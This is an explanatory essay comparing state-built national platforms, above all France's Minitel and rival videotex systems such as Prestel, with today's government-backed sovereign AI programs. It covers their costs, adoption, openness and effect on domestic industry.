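# State-built national digital platforms and the prospects for sovereign AI programs

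## What counts as a state-built platform and as a sovereign AI program

Since the 1960s governments have paid for national computers, data networks and online services, often because they did not want to depend on foreign companies for them. The best-known result is Minitel, a French online service that people used through a small terminal connected to the telephone line. France's post and telecommunications ministry, the PTT, began rolling it out in 1983 and gave the terminals away. The network closed in 2012, long after most of its users had moved to the internet. Governments now spend money on artificial intelligence (AI) for similar reasons. They buy computing centers, sponsor AI models in national languages and assemble national collections of data, usually under the label "sovereign AI". How far the older projects can serve as a guide to the newer ones depends first on what counts as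 a "state-built platform" and a "sovereign AI program", and both terms are loose.

### State-built platforms

A state-built platform is a digital system that a government or public body designs, funds and launches, and on which others offer or use services. Whether a system qualifies depends on who pays for it, who runs it, and who may offer services on it.

| System | Who pays | Who runs it | Who may offer services | Kind |
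|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel | The French state, which also took a share of service revenue | The PTT, later France Télécom, for the network; private firms for their own servers | Firms with state approval | State-built platform |
| Early internet | US government agencies | Universities, contractors and the agencies | Mainly research institutions | State-funded research network |
| Galileo, the European satellite navigation system | The European Union | An EU agency | Anyone who builds on its free signal | State-built platform |
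| Mistral, a French AI developer | Mostly private investors | The company | The company, and anyone who builds on the models it publishes | Private national champion |

Minitel relied more on private firms than its reputation suggests. The PTT ran the network and collected the money, but private firms wrote most of the services and ran them on their own machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* calls the result "a public platform for private innovation". Minitel still meets the definition because a public body designed the system, paid for it and put it into service.

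A state-funded research network differs from a state-built platform in that it isn't offered to the general public, even though public money builds both and outsiders use both. The American agencies that financed the early internet wanted to connect researchers and military sites, and the rules of the publicly funded backbone kept ordinary commercial traffic off it into the 1990s. Nobody was trying to sign up households, so we would learn very little from comparing its 1985 user numbers with Minitel's.

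A technology required by law differs from a state-built platform in who pays for it. If a government orders banks to adopt a national encryption standard, private firms bear most of the cost and run the systems, while the state mainly issues the order. Because adoption is compulsory, heavy use does not show that anyone wanted the product.

A national champion is a private company that a government favors with capital, contracts or political support. Mistral is hard to classify because its shareholders are so mixed. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors, along with Nvidia and several American venture funds. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc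 (2026) describes as the European Commission's in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, co-led the round. Because of this mix, Boero (2026) asks in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* how far the "French champion" label still fits. Having public shareholders does not make Mistral a public service, and it remains a private firm that sells to customers in many countries. It can still supply a government program. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) mentions Morocco's partnership with Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

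### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that represent the strength of the connections inside the program. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

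Most developers therefore start from a base model, which someone else has trained, and continue training it on chosen data, such as legal texts or text in a national language. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of what training from scratch does. Inference is the computation a finished model runs to answer a user's question. A country that has trained a model still has to pay for inference every day that people use it.

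Both training and inference need compute, a term for either processing capacity (the chips and the data centers that house them) or the number of operations a training run takes. The most important chips are accelerators, which perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors are the most familiar kind.

The Korean model A.X K1 illustrates these quantities. A consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom built it with government support and announced it in December 2025. It has 519 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and 33 billion parameters are active at any one time. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the first and longest stage of training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia accelerators and used roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives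 about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for this stage.

The consortium then put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes A.X K1 an open-weight model. Publishing the weights lets other people reuse, modify or adapt a model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, provided they have the hardware to run it. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, which the company or its government can end. Neither can remotely delete a copy of the weights that a ministry has already downloaded to its own data center, although the developer may decline to publish the next version.

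### Sovereign AI programs and their extent

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to build or control AI models, computing capacity or data within a country. Usage varies elsewhere. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites an IBM definition under which a single organization can have AI sovereignty.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public count of such efforts, the Sovereign AI Index. The August 2026 update lists 184 projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places them in 67 countries, plus the European Union as a body. A project may be one supercomputer, model or dataset, so a national program can account for several.

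CNAS found one project in January 2023 and, Chavez reports, 139 by January 2026. Governments launched 41 more in the first half of 2026. (The total is 184 rather than 180, presumably because CNAS also added older projects it had missed.) Ten countries entered the index for the first time in those six months, all of them low- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea.

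About one country in three now backs a qualifying project, but the commitment is often limited. Forty percent of the countries in the index have exactly one project. Ten countries hold nearly 40 percent of all projects, and India has the most, with 11. CNAS names only India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan as examples of places with working programs that cover all of compute, models and data.

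Of the projects, 59 percent concern infrastructure (such as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer), 32 percent concern models (such as Switzerland's Apertus or Chile's Latam-GPT), and 9 percent concern data. The share for infrastructure is growing, and infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026, while data made up 5 percent. These shares are approximate. CNAS presents the percentages as shares of all 184 projects and counts a project that spans two types under both. Any double counting would push the total above 100 percent, but the total is exactly 100. CNAS also gives a figure of about 63 model projects, which would be 34 percent of 184 rather than 32.

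What gets into the index matters more than a point or two of arithmetic. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology paper from April, sets three tests:

1. The government must give material support, with both a document (a law, a contract, a grant agreement) and a contribution (money, land, tax credits, computing time).
2. The project must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for the sake of security, the economy, or language and culture.
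3. The investment must be more than trivial. Where budgets are public, the floor is $2 million of government money for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where they are not, CNAS's researchers judge from the hardware, the size of the model and the evidence that public resources reach the project.

Computing equipment must be located in the country or, for regional programs, in the region, but models and data may be held abroad. CNAS excludes regulation without investment, corporate "sovereign" products without government backing, and routine purchases of commercial AI services. It also excludes the United States and China, so readers cannot use the index to compare those two countries' efforts with the rest of the world's.

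These rules give very different projects equal weight in the total. A dataset with $250,000 of public money counts as much as Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, which has a listed budget of $3.54 billion. A joint European program appears once under its own name, and its national facilities can appear again under their host countries. A project that has only been announced can also count if formal documents support it, though CNAS cautions that some of these projects may never materialize.

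CNAS's investment totals are a fair guide to which governments have announced the most, but they are a poor measure of how much computing capacity exists. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. But the totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not reliably separate them. Individual entries can also mislead. Abu Dhabi's cloud has somewhat more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. Dividing its budget by 4,000 gives about $885,000 per accelerator, many times what such a chip costs, so the budget must cover a great deal besides the chips. The entry for Poland's Helios supercomputer gives no budget.

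### Five measures of success

The index describes what governments put in: hardware, budgets, sponsors, suppliers, license terms. It has no field for how many people use a project. Judging whether a state-built platform or a sovereign AI program has worked takes other measures, and five of them apply to both:

1. **Voluntary use**: how many people or organizations use the system, and how much, when they could do without it or choose another.
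2. **Length of service**: how many years it stays in operation with real users.
3. **Effect on domestic industry**: the firms, skills and exports that the country has because of the project.
4. **Public cost**: what the public spends on it, less what it earns back.
5. **Reduction of foreign dependence**: how much of the service would continue if a foreign supplier or government cut off its part.

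Each of these measures can mislead. Governments can inflate use by making a service compulsory, and a system may last only because leaving it is expensive. Low cost means little without use. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, warn that sovereign AI systems may end as stranded or underused investment, and a half-idle computing center is poor value even if it came in under budget. A model's rank on technical tests is not among the five measures, because a weaker model can still be good enough for the job. Where weakness matters, it should show up as low voluntary use.

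Minitel does very well on use. History of Information's *The Minitel* reproduces a passage giving France Télécom's estimate that 25 million people, in a population of 60 million, were using it at the end of 1999. Some of that use was not fully voluntary, since the government came to require Minitel for tasks such as university registration, but use of the chat rooms, which earned the most money, was voluntary. Minitel also operated for nearly thirty years, a long time for any online service. Its net cost is harder to judge, because the state bought millions of terminals and gave them away, then recovered part of the expense by keeping a third of many providers' revenue.

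Minitel's record on industry and foreign dependence is mixed, partly because of a policy that helped make it popular. French manufacturers built the terminals, and French entrepreneurs built profitable businesses on the network. The planners had also hoped to create a market for French server computers, but the PTT let service providers choose their own machines. Many wanted Unix, an operating system that French manufacturers such as Groupe Bull did not support well enough, so they bought from AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments instead. According to IEEE Spectrum, Minitel enlarged the American presence in French telecommunications. A rule favoring French servers might have helped Bull, but it would have meant fewer or worse services and probably fewer users.

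Switzerland's Apertus has nearly the opposite profile. The Swiss trained it from scratch, and it performs well below the frontier. The canton of Ticino nevertheless fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result beats Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, at that task. The gain in independence is limited, because Llama Scout is also an open-weight model and Ticino could have run it on its own machines without Meta's continuing consent. Apertus does add Swiss control over how the model was made and what the next version will contain. Ticino's translation work counts as voluntary use, but on a small scale. Neither Apertus nor any other project in the index can yet have a long record of service, because CNAS admits only projects that began, or received new investment for AI, after December 1, 2022.

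## How Minitel worked and gained its users

France built a national online service only a few years after giving most households a telephone. In the late 1960s, it had thirteen telephones per hundred inhabitants, compared with twenty-one in Britain and nearly fifty in Sweden and the United States, according to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*, a chapter in an online history of computer networks. In part of the French network, operators still connected calls by hand. *Videotex, the Internet, and Innovation in France and the United States*, an essay from the Mercurians, a group of communications historians, reports that about 15 percent of French homes had a telephone in 1970, compared with 87 percent of American homes.

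After his election in 1974, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing put the engineer Gérard Théry in charge of the Direction générale des télécommunications (DGT), the telecommunications arm of the PTT, and obtained 100 billion francs for new lines and digital exchanges. The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) reports that 74 percent of homes had a telephone by 1981 and 95 percent by 1989. The DGT wanted more traffic on its modern network. It also had an overloaded directory enquiries service and a paper directory that went out of date as fast as new subscribers joined. *Télétel un peu d'histoire* (1985), published in the DGT's own journal, *Revue française des télécommunications*, lists these problems among the reasons for the project.

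The more ambitious reason came from *The Computerization of Society*, a government report delivered in January 1978. Giscard had asked two finance officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, what the spread of computers would mean for France. They argued that computing would soon spread from large organizations to everyone through the telephone network, and they called this combination of computing and telecommunications *télématique*. American firms dominated computers and databases, so if France only bought their products, it would depend on a foreign power for something as basic as electricity. Nora and Minc wanted the state to build the common parts (standard networks, computing centers, databases) and leave private firms to compete in offering services over them. They expected demand from those firms to help French makers of hardware and software grow. The report's paperback edition sold 125,000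 copies in a decade.

The DGT had begun turning laboratory prototypes into Minitel the autumn before Nora and Minc's report, largely because Britain was developing a rival system. RESENDEM's *Chronologie telematique France* records a proposal for an electronic directory one week after the report, the founding of the data network company Transpac in March 1978, and Théry's order for a household trial in June. The report brought the project more money and a higher priority. Théry had preferred a nationwide fax service, but it never won comparable backing and was reduced to a printer accessory for Minitel.

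### From the terminal to the provider's computer

Minitel was the name of the terminal and Télétel the name of the service, but the French soon used "Minitel" for both. The terminal combined a keyboard, a small black-and-white screen and a modem, which turns digital signals into sounds that a telephone line can carry. It did almost no computing itself. It sent keystrokes and displayed the pages that came back, each with 24 lines of 40 characters. The DGT chose common components and long production runs to keep the price down.

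Revue française des télécommunications (1986) follows a call from end to end:

1. The user dialed an access number on an ordinary telephone. For most consumer services this began with 3615. The local exchange passed the call to a gateway, the *point d'accès vidéotex*.
2. The gateway answered with a high-pitched tone. The user pressed a key marked "Connexion/Fin", and the terminal took over the line.
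3. The gateway sent a welcome page, and the user typed the short name of a service, such as SNCF for the railway.
4. The gateway converted the terminal's signals to digital form, gathered them into packets of 32 to 256 bytes, labeled each packet and sent it into Transpac, a public network built to connect computers.
5. Transpac's switches passed the packets along a route that they had set up for the call until they reached the provider's own computer. The reply came back the same way.

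A page could cross Transpac in a tenth of a second, but the telephone line to the terminal carried only 1,200 bits per second, or about 120 characters. A full screen therefore took around eight seconds to appear.

If the DGT had connected each provider's computer as an ordinary telephone subscriber instead of using gateways, a computer serving a hundred callers at once would have needed a hundred lines, and a popular one might have tied up a whole exchange. Callers would also have paid by distance. A Transpac link could carry 90 times as many videotex calls as a telephone channel, which made the cost of distance so small that the DGT could ignore it and charge by time alone. A shopkeeper in Brittany paid no more to reach a server in Marseille than one in Rennes, so every new service had a national market from the first day.

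Hart (1988) points out in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* that the DGT controlled Transpac and the main computers of the electronic directory. Nearly everything else ran on machines that the providers owned or rented. Most foreign systems of the time kept all services on the operator's computers.

### No terminals, no services

Minitel had a working network, but as a two-sided platform it also needed users to attract service providers and service providers to attract users. In 1982 neither group had much reason to join first. A terminal was a heavy expense for an average family when there were no services to use, and a company would not pay for a server that nobody could call. New technologies often fail at this stage, and a better product doesn't necessarily help, because each side still has little reason to join without the other.

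The DGT ordered terminals by the hundred thousand and lent them free to telephone subscribers in regions where the electronic directory had opened. It opened region by region between 1983 and 1986. The terminal replaced the paper directory, though subscribers who preferred paper could keep it. Elsewhere, the same terminal rented for 85 francs a month. The free loan therefore saved subscribers 1,020 francs a year, about what the terminal cost to make.

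The electronic directory was the first service, and it gave people a reason to plug the terminal in before private firms offered many services. Users could search by occupation, or by name even if they misspelled it. From May 1985 any terminal could reach the entries of all 23 million subscribers in mainland France. In the areas with free terminals, the first three minutes of each search cost nothing. Someone who had learned to look up a plumber this way knew roughly how to use the rest of the system. In 1988, 85 percent of Minitel users had consulted the directory in the previous month.

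Compulsion played a smaller part in Minitel's growth. Some people must have joined only because tasks such as university registration required it. But IEEE Spectrum places this requirement after the launch of the directory, and by the mid-1980s games, news and chat were already attracting large numbers of people who didn't have to use Minitel.

The DGT had not foreseen that users would want to talk to each other. From July 1981 to December 1982 it ran a trial with 2,500 volunteer households in and around Vélizy, near Versailles. The organizers expected people mainly to look up administrative information, but newspapers' services, with their news and games, received a third of the calls, and users turned the message service into a lively forum. Because services were free, the trial gave little evidence of what people would pay for, but it did show that the planners were poor judges of demand.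 That was a good reason to let outsiders supply most of the services.

### The Kiosk and the price of an hour

In the early 1980s, an outside firm selling five minutes of information to a stranger had to sign up a subscriber, send a bill and collect payment, all for a few francs. In 1984 the DGT introduced the Kiosk, named after the newsstand. The DGT added the charge for a Kiosk service to the caller's telephone bill, collected the money and paid the provider its share in a lump sum. Callers needed no subscription or password, and the bill did not show which services they had used.

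In round figures, an hour on the basic Kiosk tariff cost the user 60 francs, of which 40 went to the provider and 20 to the administration. The exact tariff in January 1986 was 0.77 francs for every 45 seconds:

- An hour contains 80 such units, so the user paid 80 × 0.77 = 61.60 francs.
- The provider received five-eighths, or 38.50 francs.
- The administration kept three-eighths, or 23.10 francs.

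The administration also offered a cheaper access number, 3614, for services that did not charge by the minute, such as a bank's account pages. Users paid 0.77 francs every two minutes, which also comes to 23.10 francs an hour. The administration thus earned the same hourly amount for carrying a call whether or not the provider charged for its content, so it gained from sending people to the expensive services only if they stayed connected longer.

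How much use did it take to pay for a free terminal? Lemaire, in *Le Minitel*, gives a unit cost of about 1,000 francs. The state's accounts for 1988 and 1989 point to something nearer 1,200, if one divides spending on terminals by the growth in their number, though some of the purchases must have replaced old machines. The basic sum is simple:

hours needed = cost of the terminal ÷ administration's share of an hour = 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 hours

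At 1,200 francs the figure is 60 hours, and with the exact share of 23.10 francs the range is 43 to 52 hours. Excluding the directory, the average terminal was used for about 15 hours in 1987, so at that rate it took a little over three years to reach 50 hours.

That estimate is too favorable, because the 20 francs an hour also had to pay for gateways, repairs and transmission. In 1989, costs other than buying terminals came to 758 million francs, or about 9 francs per hour of use, including directory use. That left 11 francs an hour, so it took around 90 hours of use to recover the cost of a terminal. Average use had fallen to 14 hours a year by then, which meant a wait of about six and a half years. Directory advertising, savings on paper and rental fees for the better models shortened the wait. The free terminal was a sensible investment for a state telephone monopoly, one of the few organizations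 that could wait several years for its money.

The Kiosk also moved the risk of unpaid bills from the provider to the state. If a caller did not pay, the administration bore the loss and the provider still received its share. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, judged the arrangement's legal basis inadequate. The arrangement suited small firms well. They needed no billing department, and setting up an information service could cost as little as 100,000 francs, the price of a hundred terminals.

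### Growth, and who accounted for it

Once terminals and the Kiosk were in place, growth in users and growth in services began to reinforce each other. In 1985 two new services opened every day. The figures below come mainly from the OECD. Those for 1985 are from *Revue française des télécommunications*, and the 1990 figures for terminals and services and the first count of services are from *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*.

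| Year | Terminals | Services | Hours of use a year, without the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 120,000 | 142 | no figure |
| 1985 | 1.4 million | 1,500 | no figure |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | 52.4 million |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | 70.1 million |
| 1990 | 5.6 million | nearly 15,000 | 78.7 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 89.7 million |

The free terminals and the Kiosk spread in the same two or three years, so their effects on this growth are hard to separate. The DGT's journal attributed most of the growth to the terminals and to national coverage, and contrasted France with Britain and Germany, where few people had the equipment. The journal was not neutral, but later attempts to sell the system abroad support its explanation to some extent, because Minitel without free terminals did not take off anywhere else.

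The growth in traffic overloaded the network. On June 18, 1985, with traffic above 2.5 million calls a day, Transpac's switches came close to full load for the first time, and previously unseen software faults caused them to refuse some calls and cut off others. People who could not get through dialed again, which made the overload worse. The disruption affected companies that used Transpac for their own data traffic as well as people using chat services. The DGT restricted Kiosk calls, slowed the delivery of terminals over the summer and reopened all access on July 12. It then built separate switches for the Kiosk traffic. Even so, it reached 3 million terminals within a year of its target date, the end of 1986, but it never reached the 8 million it had planned for the early 1990s.

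In 1991, with 6 million Minitel terminals in service, only 17 percent of French homes had one, and the share later peaked at about 22 percent. Many of the other terminals were in offices. The OECD's study puts the share of residents with access at home or at work at 38 percent in 1989, while *The Era of Fragmentation* puts it at nearly 30 percent in 1990. Either figure was very high for the time. In the United States, which had more than four times the population, the two largest online services together had just over a million subscribers in 1990. The project had promised to prevent a society divided between those with and without access to information, but people with more education, higher incomes and better jobs remained far more likely to have a terminal and to use it. Although the terminal was free, users paid for calls, and an hour of chat cost about $8, more than twice the American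 minimum wage.

Most people used Minitel briefly. In 1993 some 14.5 million users spent 89.7 million hours on services other than the directory, or about half an hour each per month. A minority used it much more. In 1987 the chat services known as *messageries*, many of them sexual, accounted for 2 million hours a month, nearly half of all consumer use. Because the telephone bill did not name the services, some employees chatted from the office at the company's expense, and many firms responded by blocking 3615. The embarrassed government promoted business services instead. By 1988 business services accounted for 27 percent of time online, personal chat 19 percent, the directory 18 percent, banking 11 percent, consumer services and games 10 percent each, and general information 5 percent.

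The chat rooms were still important to Minitel's finances. They generated traffic when the network had a few million terminals and few other services that people would pay for by the hour. If the administration had been stricter, the service would have been more respectable, but its deficit would have been larger.

### When Minitel began to pay

The most hostile assessment came from the Cour des comptes in 1989, and a report that year by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, sets out its findings. By the end of 1987 the program had cost 8.307 billion francs, excluding early research, trials and state aid to the press. The auditors counted 1.16 billion in savings and receipts and 1.779 billion in telephone traffic revenue against this, which left a shortfall of about 5.37 billion francs. They called the program's profitability "uncertain". The administration's forecasts did little to reassure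 them, since a 1988 simulation still showed a deficit of 4.1 billion francs in 1995, and the plan for breaking even assumed a monthly fee of 10 francs on every terminal from 1990.

Paul Quilès, the minister responsible, replied that the auditors had left out Transpac's net income from Minitel, and that a project of this size needed a longer test. He also resisted the monthly fee because it might stop the growth that the rest of the project depended on. His point about Transpac was fair, since the DGT owned the company and Minitel had filled its lines. An account that includes the cost of the terminals should also include the income they produced.

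A second report by the Sénat, on the 1990 budget, does the sum his way:

| Millions of francs | 1988 | 1989 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 1,874 | 1,907 |
| of which terminal purchases | 1,030 | 1,149 |
| Receipts and savings of France Télécom alone | 1,485 | 1,963 |
| Contribution from Transpac | 287 | 327 |
| Balance with Transpac | −102 | +383 |
| Balance without Transpac | −389 | +56 |

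(France Télécom was the DGT's new name from 1988. The last line is calculated by subtraction from the others.) Minitel made its first annual surplus in 1989 with or without Transpac included, although without it the surplus was very small. Including Transpac has more effect on the size of the accumulated loss. With Transpac, the deficit for 1984 to 1987 was 4.076 billion francs, and the program was still about 3.8 billion behind at the end of 1989.

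It is less clear whether Minitel ever made up the difference. The prospects were decent, because terminal purchases made up 60 percent of costs in 1989 and the number of terminals grew much more slowly after 1990. Lemaire reports France Télécom's claim that it recovered its investment in ten years, and puts the total for Minitel and the directory at around 20 billion francs. *The Era of Fragmentation* suggests instead that overall profit came in the later 1990s, if at all. Minitel probably paid back most or all of the state's investment, but slowly, and nobody would have known this in 1985.

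In the meantime, telephone customers carried the loss. The DGT had no competitors, so it could use income from ordinary calls to support Minitel and initially set prices below cost to attract users. The OECD's study cites the American researchers Thomas Housel and William Davidson, who thought the project would never have existed without this subsidy. Households that did not use Minitel helped pay for the terminals of users, who were wealthier on average.

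Supporters preferred a wider measure, the value added by the whole sector, which a study by the firm Tersud put at 6 billion francs in 1988. The Sénat's committee relied on this figure when it sided with the minister. The figure is a weak defense because it includes the work of advertisers and equipment suppliers as well as effects on other industries, and some of those people would have found other work without Minitel. It does show that a real industry, with more than 12,000 jobs, had grown up around the network.

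### French terminals, American servers

The terminal makers had the safest part of that business. Telic-Alcatel supplied the first machines, and Matra and La Radiotechnique's TRT joined it later. About 7 million terminals at 1,000 francs each brought them some 7 billion francs, nearly all of it from one customer. By the end of 1985 French firms had exported 50,000 terminals, including 30,000 that Matra sent to North America. The American company US Videotel later ordered 60,000 from Telic-Alcatel, as the government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. The two batches together equal less than 2 percent of the number built for France. People abroad used the French services for about 231,000 hours in 1994, or roughly a quarter of one percent of use at home. Most of the services were in French and dealt with French trains, banks and shops.

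Nora and Minc had also wanted to lift the French computer and software industries. French suppliers' success depended on the buyer, and they did well when it was the state. The DGT ran the directory's five regional databases on Mini 6 machines from Groupe Bull, with two at each site. The French software company Cap Sogeti coordinated the project and later built a videotex system for Norway's telephone administration.

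The private providers who chose American Unix machines over Bull's needed servers that could hold many conversations at once. Unix let many users share one computer, and it ran on machines that a small firm could afford. The DGT's technical rules applied only to what a server sent into the network, so some providers ran their services on IBM PCs or even Commodore Amiga home computers. Few private providers chose IBM's large business machines either, according to *The Era of Fragmentation*.

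## Three kinds of openness, from videotex to the internet

The freedom that let French providers choose American servers is one reason some historians describe Minitel as an open system. Its reputation in Silicon Valley is the opposite. Veterans there, according to IEEE Spectrum, treat it as a lesson in how not to run an online service, and blame the government's part in it. Each side is right about part of the system, because "open" can mean at least three things:

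- Service openness concerns who may offer a service to the system's users, and on what terms.
- Network openness concerns who may connect another network, so that people on each can reach people and services on the other.
- Standard openness concerns who may change the technical rules, such as the page format, or start using new ones without asking permission.

A system can do well on one of these and very badly on another, and Minitel did.

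### How open Minitel was

Minitel scores best on service openness. Providers ran their own computers and software, and the administration carried all of them on equal terms. The administration occasionally barred a service for breaking the law, for example by serving as a market for prostitution, but the provider had a right to due process and could sue if the decision was arbitrary. By contrast, private American operators of the time could drop content whenever it suited their business.

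However, providers needed state approval to connect a server. A law of July 1982 required prior authorization for services, a decree of January 1984 set out the procedure, and the gateways connected callers only to approved computers. The Kiosk, where providers made their money, at first admitted only established publishers. Between 1979 and 1982, French officials had debated a network open to anyone, but newspaper owners, who feared that online services would ruin them, successfully lobbied against the idea.

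Entrepreneurs got around the rule by printing fake newspapers, which became known as the "ghost press", to win recognition as publishers and so gain access to the Kiosk. Other firms bought access from someone who already had it. The administration was usually happy to connect them, since it took a share of their revenue. In practice the rule made firms pay to enter more than it kept them out, and some of that money presumably went to the publishers who had asked for the rule.

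Minitel had almost no network openness. It used a nonstandard version of X.25, the international standard for public data networks, and private servers could not connect directly to one another. Everything went through Transpac, which let the administration bill for the Kiosk and attempt censorship. The OECD considered the closed network attractive to businesses because outsiders could not get in. By its figures, 80 percent of French businesses used Minitel. The terminal could dial any computer over an ordinary telephone line, as *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* points out, but callers who did so lost access to the Kiosk and Transpac, and few people did.

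Standard openness was low too, although France Télécom published the rules. It gave providers dozens of free brochures and a quarterly newsletter, so anyone could learn how to build a service. But only France Télécom could change the page format of 24 lines by 40 characters, and a new format would have meant replacing millions of terminals. The OECD concluded that a mass rollout of this kind can evolve only in large, expensive leaps. Other firms did connect equipment to the terminal's serial port, including printers, card readers, and controls for heaters and burglar alarms.

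Users had some influence over the standard, mostly by rejecting changes. In late 1984 engineers added a feature that saved the last page visited, so users could resume an interrupted session. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, people returned some 3,000 terminals, and the PTT dropped the feature.

### Britain, West Germany, Canada and San Francisco

Minitel was one of several systems based on videotex, which sent pages of text and simple graphics over telephone lines to a terminal or television. Britain's Prestel came first, in 1979. The table compares Minitel with Prestel, two other government projects, and 101 Online, an attempt to bring Minitel to San Francisco.

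| System | Terminal | Where services ran | How users paid | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel | Free loan, or 85 francs a month | Providers' own computers | On the telephone bill, mostly by the minute | 6.5 million terminals in 1993 |
| Prestel | In 1981, £450 to £1,500 for an adapted television, £200 for an adaptor, or £18 to £30 a month | Post Office computers, with links to outside ones from 1982 | Telephone bill, plus a quarterly bill for subscription, time and priced pages | Peak of about 90,000 subscribers |
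| Bildschirmtext (West Germany) | A television with a decoder, and a modem from the post office | Mainly the post office's computers | By the page (up to 9.99 marks) or by the minute | About 60,000 in 1986 |
| Telidon (Canada) | Lent for some trials, otherwise bought | Computers of telephone companies and their partners | For the farmers' service, $150 a year and $25 an hour | 500 to 1,000 terminals in one of the larger trials |
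| 101 Online | Not free | One office in San Francisco | No figure | No figure; it closed after a short time |

The Prestel prices come from Davenport (2023), *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium*, and the peak figure comes from the Science Museum's *Deccafax Viewdata terminal, 1979-1994*. Another count gives Prestel 95,460 terminals at the end of 1988. The difference between the two counts is small compared with the million sets that Prestel's first director had hoped for by 1984.

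Prestel's formal terms made it easier to publish there than on the Kiosk. The Post Office, whose telecommunications arm became British Telecom (BT), acted as a common carrier, renting space to anyone without editing what they wrote. It also took only 5 percent of the price of a page, while the French administration kept about a third of the basic Kiosk tariff. But Prestel providers rented pages on the Post Office's computers and could not run their own programs there, which ruled out most of what made Minitel popular.

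Prestel's providers also had to pay before they had customers. By 1981 the fixed charge was about £5,000 a year, plus £5 for each page:

- At a price of one penny a page, the provider kept 0.95 pence.
- Covering the fixed charge took 5,000 ÷ 0.0095, or about 526,000 page views a year.
- At the end of 1981 all users together looked at 190,000 pages a day, and there were 153 main providers. That comes to about 453,000 views a year for each.

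The average provider would therefore have lost money even if it had charged for every page, and many pages were free. A Minitel provider had to find a server, but the administration took most of its share only as revenue came in.

West Germany's post office, the Bundespost, tested Bildschirmtext in Düsseldorf and Berlin from 1980, and the federal post minister launched it nationally at a Berlin trade fair in 1983. The planners started from Prestel's specifications and added sharper graphics and some features from Minitel. Customers could use only the Bundespost's own modem. Early forecasts of a million users by 1986 were about seventeen times too high. The service grew much larger in the 1990s, when it began to offer internet access.

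Canada's Department of Communications announced Telidon in August 1978. Telidon was more a set of technical standards than a single service, and telephone companies, broadcasters and newspapers each built their own systems with it. Its graphics were much better than Minitel's because it sent instructions for drawing a picture instead of building one from blocks. Its developers also let others improve the standard. The American telephone company AT&T added characters that users could design and a way to store a drawing for reuse, and the result became a North American standard in 1983. Telidon thus did better than Minitel on standard openness. But the hardware stayed expensive, users soon ran out of pages that interested them, and the government ended its support in March 1985.

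### Who made Prestel's computers

Sources disagree about the machines that stored Prestel's pages. IEEE Spectrum describes a single IBM mainframe at the General Post Office. Our Computer Heritage's *GEC Computers Ltd* (2015), a history of the British manufacturer, reports that the Post Office developed Prestel on GEC's 4000 series minicomputers, and that most of the world's national videotex systems used the same series.

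Prestel almost certainly ran on GEC computers. Technical descriptions of the service name the model, the GEC 4082, and its GEC operating system. The service also did not run on a single mainframe, since by July 1981 it had 18 retrieval computers in cities around Britain. IBM did develop the network for Bildschirmtext, so Spectrum may have confused the British and German systems.

Prestel shows an advantage of central hosting for industrial policy. The British government directed public bodies such as the Post Office to buy British computers, and one public body bought all of Prestel's, whereas Minitel's thousands of providers chose their own. It was not a large order. At a standard price of a little over £200,000 each, the 18 machines would have cost about £4 million. But GEC went on to sell similar systems around the world until the web ended that market.

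### Which difference mattered most

The price of the terminal is the most obvious explanation for Minitel's lead, and a British trial supports it. Starting in October 1978, a research firm followed 1,550 volunteers who had agreed to take a Prestel set free for six months. Among households, 78 percent considered the system an expensive luxury. Two months after installation, about a quarter of households said they might keep the set after the trial, and almost half said they would not. Of the businesses, 52 percent planned to continue. BT launched the service before it had the results. It also depended on television manufacturers, which were slow to build the sets because the previous novelty, teletext, had disappointed them.

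Besides the price, the volunteers complained about what Prestel offered. They already had newspapers, radio and television, and many did not find enough on Prestel to justify paying for another source. They also asked for messaging, which the brochures had promised but the service did not yet offer. A limited version arrived two years later, but it worked only between users connected to the same computer. In France, outside firms could write chat programs and run them on their own servers without waiting for the telephone administration to supply one.

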